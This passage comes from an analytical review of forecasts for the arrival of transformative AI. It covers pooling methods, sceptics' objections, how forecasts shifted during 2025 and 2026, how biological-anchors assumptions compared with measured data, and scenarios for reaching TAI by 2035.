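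Qureshi replied that the individual changes of mind still count, because people such as Cotra, Bengio and Hinton made them deliberately and for stated reasons. Sarma and colleagues point out that the most ambitious single project of the 1980s boom, a database of general knowledge called Cyc, received about $500 million over a decade, while a few technology companies now invest more than $300 billion a year in AI infrastructure. But they add that companies may be spending out of fear that a competitor will get there first, which would make the spending weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

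Even a lasting trend would add less to the argument than it seems to. Someone who expects to move a forecast earlier next year should move it now, so the latest forecasts should already reflect whatever caused the past changes. The trend is additional evidence only if forecasters react too slowly. They may, but Qureshi did not argue that they do.

### Forecasts that repeat each other

Qureshi also considered information cascades, in which people adopt a view because others hold it. For example, respondents to the British poll may have picked up their dates from Metaculus, and Americans may have picked up theirs from the heads of AI companies. A date that spreads this way appears many times in a table but is only one piece of evidence. Qureshi thought it extremely difficult to tell which forecasts repeated others.

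Some of the forecasts are not fully independent of each other. Epoch AI notes in its 2023 literature review that Cotra's personal forecast used the same model as biological anchors, with updated inputs, and that Karnofsky drew on several published models. These two forecasts and biological anchors supply three of the eight medians in the band, but may amount to little more than one independent opinion. The two groups of experts in the tournament are not fully independent either, since they debated the questions with the same superforecasters.

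The scaling hypothesis raises a similar problem. Qureshi listed it as conceptual support in addition to the forecasts, but both quantitative models already assume it, and many of the individual forecasters probably do too. Qureshi acknowledged that this shared assumption may partly explain why the models' dates are close, and that the review did not examine the arguments for and against scaling in depth. Qureshi did so in 2025 in Convergence Analysis' *Pathways to short TAI timelines*, which describes seven scenarios of rapid progress and argues that TAI by 2035 is plausible.

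Sarma and colleagues advise against averaging forecasts as if they were independent, and warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. They consider any specific date weak evidence, but rate the general movement towards earlier dates as a highly robust signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models. This rating seems too generous. ChatGPT and its successors impressed people using all three methods at about the same time, so the movement shows that the same evidence persuaded many people rather than providing three separate measurements.

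### Hanson's and Mitchell's objections

Hanson argues that we should distrust forecasts such as "TAI will arrive within 40 years" because of how people think about distant events. According to construal-level theory, an idea from social psychology, people think about the near future in detail and notice the difficulties, but they put too much trust in simple, abstract theories when they think about the far future.

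The gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates gives Hanson's objection some support, if going through particular occupations made respondents notice the difficulties. But his own forecast of more than a century is at least as abstract as the forecasts he criticises. The objection is also weaker against people who expect TAI within a few years and work on AI systems every day.

In *Why AI is harder than we think*, Melanie Mitchell argues that belief in short timelines depends on four fallacies.

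- **Treating narrow success as a first step towards general intelligence.** Mitchell borrows a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and thinks it is on the way to the moon.
- **Assuming that what is hard for people is hard for machines.** Go is difficult for people, but charades may be much more difficult for a computer.
- **Describing programs with human words.** Terms such as "learning" and "understanding" make machines seem closer to human intelligence than they are.
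- **Assuming that intelligence is all in the brain.** If thinking depends on having a body, a program without one may never reach human level.

Qureshi reported these arguments without evaluating them, except to note that developers could give an AI system sensors and limbs if it needed a body. The arguments affect some forecasts more than others. The objection to describing AI in human words doesn't affect the Direct Approach, which assumes nothing about understanding. The argument about bodies matters for HLMI, which includes physical tasks, but much less for TAI if automating scientific research done on computers would be enough to transform society.

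The first two fallacies are more serious because they suggest that the remaining tasks may be the hardest. Sarma and colleagues raise the same concern: a system that beats humans in 80% of domains may be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%. Newer evidence counts against Mitchell on this point. Sarma and colleagues report that in February 2026 a Google model scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning on unfamiliar puzzles that was designed to resist memorisation, but they consider it unclear how much of this is real abstract reasoning. Mitchell's arguments don't imply a date, so they are reasons to put more probability on late arrival, not to rule out early arrival.

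### What Epoch AI found by pooling

Epoch AI had already tried to do what Qureshi avoided. Its literature review took five models and five judgement-based forecasts, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to the probabilities in each, and asked eight members of staff how much they trusted each source. It then pooled the curves, using the average of the staff's weights. These were the models:

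| Model | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 11% | 20% | After 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 8% | 21% | After 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 8% | 15% | After 3000 | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Pooled | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

The three models with the latest medians take an outside view, relying more on broad historical patterns than on the details of current AI. Davidson's semi-informative priors model treats AI research as a series of trials that have all failed so far. The simplest such method is Laplace's rule, which puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. That would have given AI an even chance of success on the first trial, so Davidson used more general rules with a lower starting probability.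 The phase transitions model is based on how often economies have shifted to much faster growth, and the insights-based model is based on the share of the necessary discoveries that researchers have already made.

Leaving these three out and rescaling the other weights would move the pooled median from 2089 to the early 2050s. Qureshi's comparison had no outside-view model, so the agreement between its two models depends partly on which models Qureshi included.

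Qureshi could reasonably defend leaving out the outside-view models. Davidson deliberately left the capabilities of current systems out of his model, so it doesn't use relevant information that someone who has seen GPT-4 has. Epoch AI also describes models of all kinds as closer to starting points than to final forecasts. But this is a reason to give outside-view models less weight, and Qureshi needed to make that argument before treating the closeness of the other two as notable.

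The judgement-based forecasts had a pooled median of 2045. They came from the 2022 AI Impacts survey, Metaculus, Samotsvety, Cotra and Karnofsky, and Samotsvety's forecast had the largest weight, at 0.40.

Epoch AI used different pooling rules for the two sets. It took a weighted average of the models' probabilities, treating each weight as the chance that a model's assumptions are right:

P(TAI by *t*) = *w*₁P₁(*t*) + *w*₂P₂(*t*) + … + *w*ₙPₙ(*t*)

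The review combined judgements using the geometric mean of odds, because each forecaster has supposedly already considered all the evidence. The choice of rule doesn't explain the 44-year gap between the two medians. Both rules give 51% when applied to the models' stated probabilities for 2100, slightly below the 54% from the fitted curves.

The weights matter much more. One staff member gave the biological anchors model a weight of 0.83, and another gave it 0.14. The models' average probability of TAI by 2100 is 68% with the first person's weights and 33% with the second's. Epoch AI warned readers to take the pooled results "with a large pinch of salt".

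### Pooling the tournament groups

The three groups in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament are easier to pool, because they answered the same question for the same years. For 2030 their medians were 1%, 9% and 10%, which average 6.7%. To take the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

(0.0101 × 0.0989 × 0.1111)^(1/3) = 0.048

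Odds of 0.048 equal a probability of 4.6%. The result is lower than the average because the geometric mean gives more influence to the superforecasters' very low figure.

| Pooling rule | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of three groups | 6.7% | 38% | 84% |
| Geometric mean of odds, three groups | 4.6% | 37% | 85% |
| Average, both expert groups as one voice | 5.3% | 34% | 82% |
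| Geometric mean of odds, both expert groups as one voice | 3.2% | 33% | 83% |

The two expert groups gave almost the same answers, so one could argue that they should count as one. Counting them that way lowers the average for 2050 from 38% to 34%. The results for 2050 and 2100 differ by only a few percentage points between rules, but for 2030 the highest result is about twice the lowest. The choice of rule therefore matters most for the near-term probabilities on which the case for urgent preparation depends.

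Qureshi did not pool the forecasts into a single figure, and so avoided choosing weights that would have been hard to defend and mixing forecasts for different milestones. Readers can also see that superforecasters and experts disagree, which a single figure would hide. However, the review never gives a probability of early arrival, so nobody can use it to decide how much to spend on preparing for one. Saying that most medians fall in a certain band is also still a form of pooling, because it counts every forecast equally, although Qureshi did not think they deserve equal weight.

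In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord also starts from the disagreement, but argues that the right response to continued disagreement among well-informed people is a broad probability distribution over dates. A narrow one would require near-certainty that many equally competent people are wrong. Ord's median is 2038, and he gives an 80% chance that TAI arrives between three and 100 years from now.

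This is pooling too, and Ord suggests that simply mixing the distributions of three experts who disagree is a reasonable approach. The breadth of the result depends on whom one includes. Adding Hanson would lengthen it by many decades, and using only the heads of AI companies would make it very short. But a broad distribution at least shows how likely the early and late dates are, which Qureshi's band of medians does not.

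### How much caution?

Qureshi closes with an argument for people who remain sceptical or undecided. If TAI comes soon, governments and the AI safety community will have to act quickly and move substantial resources, so while the timing is uncertain, they should give short timelines somewhat more weight in their plans.

The argument needs only a non-negligible chance of early arrival. Qureshi sets the threshold at a 5 or 10% chance within about 15 years, and the tournament figures meet it under every pooling rule. Linear interpolation between the 2030 and 2050 figures gives a 16 to 21% chance of AGI by 2039. Even the superforecasters' figures alone give about 10%. The argument therefore holds even though the claim about medians fails, and most of the doubts about forecasting don't undermine it either.

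The conclusion, however, wrongly shifts between two senses of "short". Qureshi widened the term to cover the lower end of a 40-year range, because sceptics such as Mitchell and Hanson would reject a 30-year forecast too. This makes it easier to show that short timelines have strong support, but the need to act quickly follows only from the original, narrower sense.

Qureshi also did not say how much effort to take away from longer timelines. Suppose the chance of early arrival is *p*. Moving a unit of effort from preparing for late arrival to preparing for early arrival is worthwhile only if

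*p* × (benefit if TAI is early) > (1 − *p*) × (benefit if TAI is late)

With *p* at 10%, the unit must do more than nine times as much good in the early case. It might do so if few people are working on the problem and the danger is great. But the benefit may also be small because there is little time. Sarma and colleagues point out that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time under the shortest credible timelines.

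Ord gives a rough idea of how much to hedge against early TAI. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and Ord puts the chance of TAI within five years at about one in five, so writing one keeps about 80% of its expected value. Founding a research field or training students also takes a long time to produce results but can achieve a great deal. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, Ord guesses that it remains the best about half the time after allowing for early TAI. Ord thinks most governments and academics hedge too little against early arrival, while people already working on AI safety may hedge too much, to the point of betting on it.

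Sarma and colleagues also recognize that precaution can go too far. Fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any amount of spending on precautions, while the losses, such as research that never happens, are hard to see. They recommend starting with measures that are useful no matter when TAI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems. Other measures make sense only on particular timelines, and they want decision-makers to state those assumptions openly and revisit them as evidence comes in. Governments can therefore begin without agreeing on a date, but those with limited budgets still have to judge how likely early arrival is before choosing between the measures that depend on it.

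## How have the forecasts changed since March 2024?

Many forecasters moved their predicted dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026, and some ended up close to where they had started.

The organisers of the 2022 tournament now regularly question a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's views on AGI from April and May 2026. To count as AGI, a commercially available system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panellists estimated the chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then gave dates assuming this happens.

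The median expert put the chance of agreement at 80%. Assuming agreement, the experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These dates ignore the 20% chance that the panel does not agree this century, so 2050 is not an ordinary median. The overall chance by 2050 is roughly

0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8), at about 2057 if the conditional chance rises in a straight line between the last two dates. Superforecasters also gave the condition an 80% chance, and their conditional median was 2047.

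| Source | Figure in the review | Newer figure |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, AGI | 50% by 2031 (February 2024) | 50% by November 2030 (after mid-May 2026) |
| Domain experts, AGI | 46% by 2050, 87% by 2100 (2022) | About 40% by 2050, 80% by 2100 (April–May 2026) |
| Superforecasters, AGI | 21% by 2050, 75% by 2100 (2022) | About 40% by 2047, 80% by 2100 (April–May 2026) |
| Biological anchors, TAI | 50% by 2052 (2020) | 2030 (2025 rerun of a later version with new data) |

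The experts' probabilities for AGI have barely changed, while the superforecasters' have risen to match them. In 2022, the domain experts thought AGI by 2050 was more than twice as likely as the superforecasters did. The comparison is rough because the 2022 tournament had different participants and relied on Nick Bostrom's judgment of whether AGI existed.

The institute asked one question in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, which allows a better comparison. The question uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the level they expected AI to reach by 2040 rose by 0.20 for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

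Level 9 is also close to the definition of TAI. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that AI would be at level 9 or above by 2040, although their answers on AGI imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the gap may come from comparing an average with a median. AI could also transform society without outdoing top professionals in every office job, in which case TAI would arrive earlier than the AGI forecasts suggest.

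The expert panel's forecasts still fit Platt's Law, which puts medians about 30 years ahead. The panel's overall median of about 2057 is 31 years away, and the domain experts' median in 2022 was 33 years away. The Metaculus median is now a little over four years away, so people who forecast AGI no longer share a typical time horizon, if they ever did.

### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

The swing is easiest to follow on Metaculus. The median forecast for its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) was April 2030 at some point before the spring of 2025, and June 2033 by the end of October 2025. It was still 2033 in February 2026, according to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. After mid-May, the median was November 2030.

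The late end of the distribution moved more than the middle. In October 2025 Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that AGI would arrive after June 2045, while the newer forecast gives the same chance that it will arrive after October 2036. Many of them seem to have stopped expecting a long delay without becoming much more confident of a very early date.

Individual forecasters changed their dates in the same way. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, tracked a group of them and found that during 2025 only one, the writer Benjamin Todd, moved his forecast to an earlier date. Dario Amodei was among those who moved theirs to a later date. Between January and April 2026, everyone in the group who changed their forecast moved it to an earlier date.

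Some changes came from revised modelling assumptions rather than from events. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how far AI would speed up AI research before that point. In mid-2026, the group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

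Others had doubts about the technology. 80,000 Hours' podcast episode on the reversal, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, points listeners to Toby Ord's essays on how inefficient reinforcement learning is for the largest models, and on evidence that recent gains came mostly from letting models compute for longer before they answer. Both the inefficiency and the reliance on longer computation would make further progress more expensive.

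By November 2026, some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive in 2027, as Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’*. The trend towards earlier dates that Qureshi described had therefore paused, reversed and resumed. Yet over more than two years, the Metaculus median moved by about a year at most, far less than it would have if the ten-year jump of 2023 had continued.

### Forecasts that have come due

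Forecasters' changes of mind don't show whether they were right. The periods covered by two of the review's early forecasts are now over or nearly over. The median respondent in the American poll expected AGI in 2025. In 2023 Amodei thought there might be an even chance of human-level AI within two or three years, a period that ends with 2026. In mid-2026, Metaculus users still expected AGI to be some years away.

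These misses are not equally bad. At least half of the American respondents named 2025 or an earlier year, so those people were simply wrong. Amodei gave a probability, and events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time. Suppose someone trusted Amodei and a sceptic equally, and the sceptic had put the chance at 10%. When the deadline passes without human-level AI, trust in Amodei should fall to

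0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.9) = 36%

This is a real loss of credibility, but a modest one.

A failed 10% forecast is even weaker evidence against a model. Epoch AI's Direct Approach gave a 10% chance of TAI by 2025, and so a 90% chance that it would not arrive by then, as happened. Someone who had trusted the model and a rival forecast of 0% equally should lower their trust in the model only from 50% to 47%. The model's median should also move slightly later. With the first 10% of the distribution ruled out, the new median is the date at which the old curve reached 55%, a little after 2033. Judging 10% forecasts properly requires many of them, of which about one in ten should come true.

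Several other early dates have not yet passed. In 2023 Sam Altman suggested AGI was four or five years away, and Jensen Huang expected AI to be fairly competitive with humans within five years. Both dates are 2028 at the latest.

### Who had been right about AI so far?

The tournament's short-range questions are a better test because participants gave probabilities for events whose outcomes are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have known answers. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks or competitions.

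| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
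| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. But the four outcomes all depended on the same improvements in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four separate ones. The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, expecting cheaper green hydrogen and far more capture of carbon dioxide from the air than there was by 2024.

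Across all the scored questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did not beat a rule that extended the current trend. The institute found practically no correlation between accuracy on these questions and participants' views on existential risk. That finding doesn't directly concern AGI dates, but it is a reason not to assume that people who forecast benchmarks well are right about the more distant future.

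Later forecasts repeated the error. In August 2025 Todd joined the institute's new panel and predicted that the best AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that this forecast was more optimistic than most of the panel's, and that AI scored 94% by September. In the panel's spring 2026 survey, all three groups expected that by the end of the year AI would complete software tasks between three and four hours long with 80% success. The evaluator METR had already measured just over three hours before the survey closed.

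AI researchers made a larger mistake about mathematics. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a fourth survey, conducted in 2024. Todd writes that more than a thousand researchers took part that December, and that their median estimate for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. Todd adds that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

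Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey in which the median forecasts for benchmarks related to AI research were mostly right, though they covered only one year, which is much easier to predict than three. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, with events they expected within six months taking six to 18 months.

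Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. Forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities but not its economic effects, which makes it harder to infer the date of TAI from benchmarks. The benchmark results overstate how far ahead of schedule AI is if a system's capacity to transform society shows mainly in its economic effects, but not if those effects just take time, as Qureshi's definition allows.

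### What biological anchors got wrong

Cotra's model can be checked in more detail because she stated her assumptions about compute separately from her predicted date. Astral Codex Ten describes a 2025 report card in which John Crox compared the assumptions of Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the model with data from Epoch AI. The relevant assumptions are much the same in both models. The figures below are yearly multiples. The assumed growth in computing power follows from the other two assumptions.

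| Input | Assumed | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in the largest training runs | About 2.8× | 3.6× |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 1.3× | 3.0× |
| Effective compute (the product) | 3.6× | 10.7× |

Both forecasters came close on spending and on the falling price of computation. They did not allow for longer training runs, which explains part of the difference in the first row. Algorithms account for about three-quarters of the shortfall in effective compute, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

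If Cotra had not slowed down the rate she took from image recognition, her figure would have been about 1.7× a year, which closes only about a third of the gap in algorithms. Her choice of task was a larger problem. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and matching a 2012 image classifier had become easy. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates for language models, all roughly 3× to 4× a year.

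Getting from GPT-3's 10²³ FLOP to 10³³ takes nearly ten years at 10.7× a year, which gives 2030. At 3.6× it takes 18 years, and longer if growth slows, as it must once companies can no longer afford to increase spending so quickly. Davidson's version, which also allows for AI speeding up AI research, had a median of 2043. Crox reran it with Epoch AI's figures and also got 2030.

The data show how fast compute has grown, but they don't confirm the 2030 forecast, because nobody can yet test whether 10³³ FLOP is enough for transformative AI. Astral Codex Ten argues that the most plausible anchor is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, and that using it alone would barely change the result. That makes the weighting of the anchors less of a concern, but the comparison with the brain is still an assumption.

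Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for treating inputs such as algorithmic progress as single values rather than ranges. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Yudkowsky was right that 2052 was too late, but part of his reason was that he expected researchers to find a new kind of method. According to Astral Codex Ten, that had not happened by early 2026, and progress with the existing method had sped up instead.

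### Seven routes to 2035

Qureshi's next report for Convergence Analysis, *Pathways to short TAI timelines* (February 2025), examines how TAI could arrive within ten years instead of comparing predicted arrival dates. It concentrates on two mechanisms.

Under the scaling hypothesis, compute scaling leads to TAI. It can do so by 2035 only if compute remains the main constraint on progress and developers obtain enough of it in time. Sceptics argue that data, electricity, money or the design of language models may become the main constraint first.

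Recursive improvement is a feedback loop in which better AI helps make AI better still. In the direct form, developers run many copies of an AI that can replace a human researcher, and these copies build a more capable generation. In the indirect form, AI brings in revenue, scientific tools or political support, which people use to develop it further. Whether the direct loop leads to TAI by 2035 depends on how soon the loop starts, how fast it runs, how long it lasts and how far away TAI is when it starts.

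| Scenario | Does scaling stall? | What leads to TAI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | No | Scaling alone |
| Rising Tide | Yes | Indirect feedback, such as revenue that pays for more compute |
| New Spark | Yes | Automated research maintains the pace, and TAI is already near |
| New Engine | Yes | Automated research speeds progress up |
| Dual Engine | No | Scaling and automated research together |
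| Two further scenarios | Not decisive | A new approach to AI |

Qureshi considers each scenario at least somewhat plausible and argues that having so many should strengthen belief in short timelines. A reader asked whether seven "plausible" scenarios make short timelines "likely". Qureshi agreed that numbers would help, but said a first attempt at a model had been "wildly sensitive to small changes" in its inputs.

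The inference is weaker than it looks because the first five scenarios are branches of one decision tree, and dividing a possibility into more branches doesn't make it more probable. A list of routes should change someone's mind only if it includes routes they had overlooked.

The routes also share assumptions. Suppose scaling has a 30% chance of producing TAI by 2035, and automated research has a 30% chance of doing so by itself. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one works would be

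1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%

But automated researchers would probably have to come from scaled-up models. If a stall in scaling cut their chance of success to 10%, the total would be only

0.3 + (0.7 × 0.1) = 37%

A second route still helps, but much less. The two scenarios that involve a new approach to AI add more independent support, because such an approach could succeed even if current methods fail, but Qureshi gives them the least attention.

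### The evidence of late 2026

One of the sceptical arguments in *Pathways* is that language models had long done badly on the ARC puzzle tests. *Pathways* acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI's o-series models had weakened this argument, and later results have largely undermined it. On the second version of the test, OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025, according to Chollet and colleagues' *ARC-AGI-2*, and its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Metaculus users had expected a best score of 96.5% by the end of 2026.

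The third version lasted no longer. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* reported that the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026. In November, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Low ARC scores are no longer evidence that current methods cannot generalise, though a sceptic can still argue that developers now prepare for each new version and that work is less tidy than a puzzle.

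The evidence on automated research is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours. Of the tasks OpenAI's agents received in October, they finished an estimated 46% without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

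Qureshi's direct loop requires AI that can do all or most of a researcher's work. An agent that fails at more than half of its short assignments cannot yet replace a researcher. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly, people would still do the remaining 54%, so the same work would go at most about 1.9 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.54). The real gain could be smaller, because people must check the results and experiments still need compute. It could also be larger if agents do useful work that nobody had time for.

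But the success rate doubled in seven months, and the loop doesn't have to start today for TAI to arrive by 2035. Scaling has not stalled either. The situation in late 2026 most resembles the beginning of Qureshi's Dual Engine scenario, with most progress still coming from scaling and human researchers.
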